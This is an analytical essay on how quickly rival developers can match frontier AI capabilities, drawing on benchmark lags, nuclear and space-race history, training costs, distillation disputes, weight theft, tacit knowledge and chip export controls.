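The choice of threshold can change a single model's lag by months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

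The lag also varies between cyber capabilities. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used far fewer simulations than short tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known flaws but trailed both on one for exploiting them.

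Amazon's Ergo shows the same unevenness at the end of 2026. Amazon released this open-weight model on 1 December, having built the infrastructure behind it from scratch in 11 months, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026). Computertrends' *AWS představo Ergo, vlastní AI model s otevřenými váhami pro softwarové inženýrství* lists Amazon's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer open-weight model, and two leading closed models. Three of the tests cover all four:

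| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

On the first two tests, both open-weight models score slightly higher than the closed ones. On the science test, Ergo's score is about a third of Opus 5.5's, and nobody knows yet how long Ergo will take to catch up.

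Amazon also has a private test based on tasks from its own businesses. Ergo scored 65.4 on it, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as Shivam reported in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so by this measure Amazon took a little over seven months to pass it. The result may overstate Ergo's ability, because Amazon designed the test and Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on seven of the eight public tests that Computertrends lists.

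This unevenness matters more for human-level AI than for the models that researchers have measured, because human-level AI is defined by a wide range of work. A rival hasn't matched it until it has caught up in every important kind of work. If a rival is four months behind on average but needs a year to catch up in science, it would take about a year to match human-level AI. A partial match could still be dangerous much sooner if it included hacking.

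### What older technology races can show

Estimates of lags in AI come from a few years of data on systems below human level. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at older technologies to see whether one project could get so far ahead that it had no serious competitor. He tabulated when different countries acquired fission and fusion bombs, long-range missiles, and the ability to launch satellites and people into space.

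The first nuclear tests form the best-known series:

| Country | First test | Years after the first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 |

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even though it made the bomb a top priority and knew that one could be built. Countries have sometimes matched a rival much faster. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union did, and sent a person into space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961.

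These lags also depend on what counts as matching. Gagarin orbited the Earth, while the first American astronaut, Alan Shepard, made a 15-minute flight that didn't reach orbit. The first American to orbit, John Glenn, flew ten months after Gagarin. Similarly, the United States tested a fusion device in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one nine months later, but the Soviet device got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955, so the lag was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test is counted.

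A country that trailed a rival in developing one nuclear weapon could still beat it to the next. China tested its first fission bomb more than four years after France, but its first fusion bomb 14 months earlier than France. AI developers that are behind may likewise overtake one another, or the leader, when a new method becomes important.

In the historical cases, determined rivals took anywhere from weeks to years to match a new capability, and the time until the second success was a poor guide to the time until the fifth. These cases can't be used to estimate a probable lag for human-level AI, because later nuclear powers had to make plutonium or enriched uranium in secret, whereas AI companies sell access to their best models and can buy or rent chips. In addition, most of the historical followers were governments, which could keep paying for a programme that earned no money.

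Lists of successes also leave out those who failed or gave up. Sweden, Switzerland and Libya worked towards nuclear weapons but abandoned them, so none of them appears in a table of nuclear tests. The Soviet Union tried to send people to the Moon, but cancelled the programme after its rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. No other country has landed people there in the 57 years since the United States did. A table of nuclear tests can also miss successes. South Africa built six nuclear bombs without a confirmed test and later dismantled them.

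Leaving out unfinished attempts makes the average lag look shorter than it is. Suppose five countries try to match a technology, and three succeed after 4, 7 and 15 years, while the other two are still trying after 20. The average for the three that succeeded is under nine years. But the median for all five is 15 years, and their average would be at least 13.2 years even if the other two succeeded immediately.

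Measurements of AI lags have a similar bias because they follow the best open-weight model on each date and ignore those that fell behind. The fastest follower's lag is the right measure for premise 3, which requires only one developer to succeed, but it can't show how many others will. If the fastest follower is six months behind, either three or thirty companies could have human-level AI a year after the first one does.

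## Why matching a capability costs less than creating it

Developers with far less money than the leaders have come within months of matching them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in June 2026 Z.ai released a model whose cyber capabilities resembled those of a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

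The developer that creates a capability pays to find out what works and then to train a model that uses those findings. A follower can avoid some of the search, and sometimes some of the training, because it gets something from the leader. This may be only news that the capability exists, or it may be a method, an employee, a set of the model's answers or the model's weights.

### Knowing that it can be done

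Once developers learn that a rival's method works, they can avoid exploring dead ends and more easily persuade managers to fund an attempt. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI announced o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. Epoch AI also estimates that training one of the later models, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

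A small team of academics also came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months they built RoseTTAFold, knowing only that AlphaFold 2 worked and the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute, but scored about 80 on a standard test on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

A company can block this route only by keeping the result completely secret, but to win customers it has to show them what its system can do.

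### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is an unusually well-documented case. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers came to have similar models.

DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3. It finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind had already begun to build larger language models, and GPT-3 encouraged that work. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google hadn't built such a model sooner because they didn't know how useful it would be.

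Groups without large computing budgets had a harder time. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 with donated computing, but the model it finished in early 2022 had only 20 billion parameters and performed worse. Meta became the first to succeed in a deliberate replication when it published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimated what each project took:

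| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better hardware probably accounts for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. If they account for a full factor of six, only a factor of about 1.2 remains for better software and everything Meta had learned from OpenAI. We can't tell from the totals whether Meta skipped experiments, because Cottier assumed that preliminary work multiplied the cost of each final run by between two and five. The case is therefore better evidence that matching a capability gets cheaper with time than that imitating a rival makes it cheap.

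The main obstacle was compute, followed by the shortage of people who knew how to train large models. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the text. A larger compute budget could partly make up for less skill. Cottier estimated that a team with $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have succeeded, because the budget could cover more mistakes.

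Publicity about GPT-3 helped followers most. They also benefited, though less, from free software for large training runs and from sponsors who paid for computing. Even so, Cottier was 85 percent confident that the only developers publicly known to have built such models in those two years were companies working on machine learning with more than $10 million in capital, either alone or with universities or states.

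### Published methods and independent discovery

Developers who use a published method don't have to repeat the experiments that led to it. In March 2022 DeepMind published research showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that anyone who applied these findings could match GPT-3 with about a third of the original compute.

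But leaders can read followers' papers too, so publication doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Some methods even help leaders more. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, which saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

A developer can block this route by not publishing, or slow it by publishing late. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

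Secrecy can't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, though the rival must then pay the full cost of its own research. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months.

Independent research could also let a poorer developer overtake the leader instead of just catching up. A shortage of chips gives the developer a reason to try risky ideas that could save compute. Epoch AI doubts that this incentive is enough, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

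### How much experimenting a follower can skip

Before starting a large training run, developers test many ideas on smaller ones. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's research compute went to such work in 2024. Press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors implied that it spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development. Josh You compared this with the cost of the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. This period starts a quarter later than the spending to allow for the delay between training and release.

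The most expensive final run was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI is assumed to have trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of the total.

No imitator could get the same models for a tenth of the price by skipping the other 90 percent, because that spending isn't all on failed experiments. It includes the cost of generating training data, which a follower also needs, and basic research that may pay off only in later models.

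If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute spending than at leading companies. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide a partial test because they disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of their final runs. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

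For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $10.40 on research compute in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. By this measure, Z.ai saved 22 percent relative to OpenAI and MiniMax saved 58 percent, both far less than 90 percent. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, final runs' share of its research compute spending falls to 12.2 percent, although that is too low because the total still includes research on video.

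Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. A follower could also save money without changing the ratio, for example by halving its spending on both experiments and final training runs. And MiniMax and Z.ai may be spending some of their research budgets on their own ideas. Still, the figures count against the simple picture of an imitator that waits for others' results and then pays for one training run.

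### Staff who change employer

Researchers who move to a rival bring practical skills that are hard to write down and knowledge of which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish. This can save the new employer months of work. Epoch AI notes that people have moved to smaller companies, such as from OpenAI to Mistral in France, but also from poorer organisations to richer ones.

Higher pay probably leads more researchers to move from Chinese AI companies to American ones than the reverse. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The law also limits what people can take with them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies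 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It gains some of the teacher's abilities without learning how anyone built the teacher. The usual steps are:

1. The developer assembles a large set of tasks in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing faulty software.
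2. It gives the tasks to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code or having another model grade them.
4. It trains the student on the rest. At each token, the training algorithm shifts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable.
5. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the algorithm rewards success.

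In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns token i probability p_i and the student assigns it q_i, training reduces the sum of −p_i log q_i over all tokens, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the chosen token, so training can reduce only −log q for that token. If the teacher gave two words probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a single answer shows only one of them, so the student needs more examples to learn both.

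The number of examples can still be small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the project when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and NDTV published the review as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

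DeepSeek used far more data, about 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, that much text would cost $160,000. Even 100 billion tokens would cost only $4 million, compared with about $1 billion for training the hypothetical first system. The answers are cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to make the teacher able to produce them. The follower still has to pay for a student capable enough to learn from them, as the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models show:

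| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. How much compute distillation saves therefore depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that distillation replaced more than 99 percent of the compute in ordinary early training on MATH, but reduced compute only several-fold on GPQA.

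It suggests that a several-fold saving is possible across a broad range of abilities, but describes the evidence as patchy. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation works better than ordinary training under some conditions and worse under others.

Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse on other tasks, particularly recalling facts. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes chips and engineers.

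### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

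On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the same accusation in an advisory that named those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost left out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

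A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. NDTV reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over using false accounts to distil a competitor's model against its terms.

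Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

These positions are closer than they sound. Suppose a follower fully made up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. If distillation reduced the compute it needed by a factor of five, everything else would have to contribute only a factor of two, and distillation would be the main reason it caught up. If distillation saved a factor of three, everything else would have to contribute a factor of 3.3, slightly more than distillation. Epoch AI's "several-fold" could describe either saving.

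Counting exchanges doesn't settle the question either. If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for such work, MiniMax's 13 million would total 130 billion tokens, enough to improve a model considerably. DeepSeek's 150,000 would total 1.5 billion, less than half of what the company used to distil R1 into smaller models. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the agencies say DeepSeek also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

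Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling chips to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. Chinese developers want credit for their engineering. A convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data, but nobody has published one. For now, the best-supported view is that distillation helped substantially and that the companies also needed considerable skill and compute of their own.

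### Released and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights spares everyone else the cost of training it. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that even the largest practical use of a model like GPT-3 would cost about a fifth as much in compute as developing one, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 68 percent. Running one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, for a day cost about $240 and produced 150 million words. He thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run such a model, but only about ten organisations had built one.

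Followers can also train released weights further, starting from the level the publisher reached. A developer can prevent this only by not publishing, since it can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Companies have changed their policies on publishing weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu, a Chinese company that had favoured closed models, moved towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1.

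Stealing a model's weights gives the thief what everyone would get if the weights were published. But the thief doesn't get the training data, software or experience needed to build a successor unless it steals or develops those too, so the stolen weights lose value as the leading developers build better models. Good security is the only real obstacle to theft. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it seemed to have played no part in the spread of models like GPT-3. That offers little reassurance about human-level AI, because its weights would be worth far more to a thief.

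### Whether the savings make up for less compute

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by finding better methods faster, by copying the leaders' methods, or by using the leaders' models. Each approach helps only to the extent that it benefits the smaller developer more than the leaders. If both sides adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, the gap between them is still tenfold.

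Faster innovation does not favour followers, since richer developers can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Copying methods gives followers little advantage, because ideas and staff move in both directions. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, while the leader continued its own work. Distillation does favour followers, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

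Epoch AI therefore concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out that they could and says its evidence is limited. Developers need much less compute if they aim only to match the leaders six months later, or to match a narrow set of skills.

### What secrecy and access limits change

Developers can make distillation harder without withdrawing a model from sale. They can verify customers, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide the model's reasoning, which Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes as what Chinese developers most want. Determined rivals have evaded such limits, often through resellers. The US agencies also suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of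 distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Withholding the model altogether is more effective. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so distillation can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. If a leader keeps a finished model private for four months and a follower then needs three months to collect its answers and train on them, distillation can't produce a match until seven months after the leader finished.

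Withholding a model has less effect on the other routes. Employees can still leave, rumours can still reveal that something works, and other developers can still discover it for themselves. A company that doesn't sell its best model also gives up income that could pay for the next one. But selling the model lets rivals learn from it, and if they could copy everything cheaply, the leader would have less reason to pay for the research.

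## Which organisations can reach human-level AI

Few organisations could afford to reproduce a frontier project, even at half the original cost. This is the main objection to premise 3. To build a leading model, a developer needs money, advanced chips, the electricity to run them, people who have trained very large models before, and managers who can make all of these work together. A project that lacks any one of them will probably fail. Predictions that others will reproduce human-level AI may therefore apply to only three or four companies.

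The objection claims both that few organisations can be the first to build human-level AI and that few can ever follow. The present leaders' wealth is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second, because a follower can wait until the same capability costs less. The difference matters greatly for safety. Governments could watch four companies indefinitely if no others could ever build human-level AI, but rules that covered only those four would soon stop working if 40 organisations could build it five years later.

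### What a place at the frontier costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. The cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run they found was GPT-4's, at $40 million. If the trend continued, such a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which they thought only a few large companies and government institutions could afford.

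The $40 million is an amortised cost. Chips keep working after a training run ends, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses value at about 32 percent a year as better chips appear, so a 100-day run uses up about 9 percent of its value. Buying the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million, 20 times the amortised figure.

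The same method can be applied to the hypothetical first system, whose training run costs about $1 billion at rental prices. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give estimates about twice as high as amortised costs, so a developer that owned its chips would lose about $500 million of their value during the run. But it would first have to buy about $5.7 billion of hardware, not including the data centre. The barrier for a newcomer therefore depends greatly on whether anyone will rent it chips.

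Staff are the other large expense. Pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost of four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, over ten times as many as GPT-3.

By 2026 the largest companies were spending on a different scale. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how four of them raised their forecasts of capital spending during the year, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds a figure for SpaceX:

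| Company | 2026 forecast made in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | – | up to $88 billion |

The October forecasts add up to as much as $828 billion, which covers data centres, chips and other equipment for every purpose, including serving existing customers. An organisation could enter the field without most of this spending. The hardware for the hypothetical system costs $5.7 billion, about 4 percent of the $145 billion in Meta's spending plan for the year. Many organisations that could never spend as much as Meta could afford this hardware, or could rent the chips for $1 billion.

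Turning money into working computers also takes time. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even $220 billion wouldn't buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The new maths*. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Cottier and colleagues found that electricity made up only 2 to 6 percent of development costs for the four models they studied, but warned that developers might struggle to secure enough power for larger clusters. A newcomer with $6 billion in cash would have to compete for chips, buildings and grid connections with companies that have already placed their orders.

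### Whether money is enough

Meta's results in 2026 are the best-known evidence that a developer can have the money and still not lead. In November its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on a broad index of capabilities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and was made by Anthropic, which isn't among the five companies in the table.

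The comparison makes Anthropic look stronger relative to Meta than it is. Fable 5.2 came out a month after Muse Wonder and cost $26.54 per task, against $6.95 for Muse Wonder, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which is not the version that scored 44.

The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. When Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October, Muse Wonder scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, so that 60 percent of the index now relies on private questions or answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new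 version, and its lead over Muse Wonder grew from one point to 13, although neither model had changed.

Meta may have trained its models on tasks too similar to the public tests, or the new index may give more weight to work Meta's models do less well, since coding and science now make up half of it. Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra are level on AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work that makes up only 5 percent of the index. The larger gap is probably the better guide to how the models compare at difficult research and programming, which matter most for building further AI, and the smaller gap is probably the better guide to how they compare at office work.

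Some of the shortfall comes from a late start. Meta released no leading model between April 2025, when it published Llama 4, and April 2026. In between, it reorganised its AI teams, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, ranked fourth on the index when the laboratory was nine months old, according to *Life After Llama*. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A new organisation with enough money had come close to the frontier in little more than a year.

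Meta has also aimed to compete on price, so it may not have tried to build the best model regardless of cost. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes it as presenting itself as a low-cost competitor, and in September no model that scored 59 or more was cheaper per task than Muse Spark 1.3. But this aim can't fully explain the result for Muse Wonder, which Meta advertised as having frontier capabilities.

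xAI has had similar ups and downs. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of how well models use tools and carry out tasks with many steps, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). In November Elon Musk, who runs the company, conceded that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported. Musk had no commercial reason to make the concession, which makes it more credible than the prediction. Even if he is right about Grok 5, xAI will have taken at least three months to match Opus 5.5, which was already available in mid-October.

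Companies have also built more capable models than rivals that spend more. In August, Kimi K3, from Moonshot, a Chinese company much smaller than Meta or xAI, scored 57, three points more than the best models from those two companies at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

Three companies held the top places in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in mid-November. Fable 5.2 came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). "Three or four firms" is therefore a fair description of who could be first. But Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers had come within months of the leaders at some point that year, which is evidence against the claim that nobody else can follow.

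*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that open-weight developers have stayed about six months behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have vastly more resources. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, had expected the richest companies to pull further ahead. He wonders whether they haven't because performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added ten points to a model's score, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be ten points behind, and one with a hundredth would be only 20 points behind. The leader would then have to spend far more than its rivals to stay slightly ahead.

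### What money can't buy directly

Meta's year of rebuilding suggests that some of what a developer needs is in its staff and their habits of working together. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it, for example in "computer files" (the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

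*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of nuclear weapons and interviews with their designers. It concludes that designers depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that if they all retired without training successors, the bomb would be partly "uninvented". Anyone who wanted one later would have to repeat something like the original invention.

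Their best evidence is how hard it was to copy a known design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the plutonium bomb, with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy it, with scientists who had helped build the original. It too took longer than the Americans had, and it ended up with a significantly different design.

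Physicists had underestimated this kind of difficulty from the beginning. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their study, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many for engineering problems the physicists hadn't foreseen.

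Tacit knowledge explains only part of the four-year delay. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, and nobody can say how much sooner it would have built a bomb with plutonium supplied. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a group willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Tacit knowledge seems to matter most to a follower that wants a weapon as good as the leader's.

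AI developers face the same problem when they train large models. They have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and what to do when a run of several weeks starts to go wrong. But software differs from bombs in ways that weaken the comparison.

The clearest difference between a bomb design and a model's weights is that the weights are the working system. A thief with enough chips can run the model without any of its makers' skill, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the parts.

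Code can only partly substitute for experience. A computer can run a training program directly, so a rival that obtained one would get much more from it than Soviet engineers got from Fuchs's sketch. But the rival would still need people to adapt the program to different chips and data and to notice when the results looked wrong. Nuclear weapons designers had programs of up to a million lines that ran on the most powerful supercomputers, yet they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement. The designers had an interest in saying so, but they also knew the programs better than anyone else.

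AI assistants might weaken the argument most. Weapons-design software only calculates what its users ask for, whereas an AI assistant can suggest why a run failed, change the code and try again. Once someone sells a human-level AI, any rival with enough money can rent many copies of it to work as capable engineers. Until then, assistants can do only part of the work, and the leading developers have the best ones first. AI developers can also learn by trial and error much faster than bomb designers, because a small training run may take hours and uses no plutonium. Tacit knowledge is therefore probably quicker to relearn in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Meta's progress from a new laboratory to fourth place in nine months fits that view, but it is only one case, and Meta could offer very high pay to people who already had the experience.

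An organisation still needs to be able to run a large project. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions that can build and manage large construction projects among the things a country needs to build nuclear weapons, along with money, physicists and uranium or plutonium. An AI developer needs similar institutions for its data centres.

### Limits set by states

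A government can also keep a rich and skilled developer from reaching the frontier by denying it chips. US rules ban selling or shipping the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. As of November 2026, the rules don't prevent those companies from using such chips remotely, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. A Chinese company can therefore train a model on chips it rents in another country.

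This makes the controls a weaker barrier for commercial developers than for armed forces. A company can accept the risk of using computers abroad, where a foreign government might cut off access, but a secret military project could hardly do so.

Despite the controls, Chinese developers are no more than several months behind on most measures, judging by Lambert's six-month estimate, in which nearly all the open-weight models are Chinese. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese companies might otherwise have been level with the leaders or ahead. Controls on chips may also matter more for human-level AI, because a country with few chips can run only a few copies of a good model, even if it can train one.

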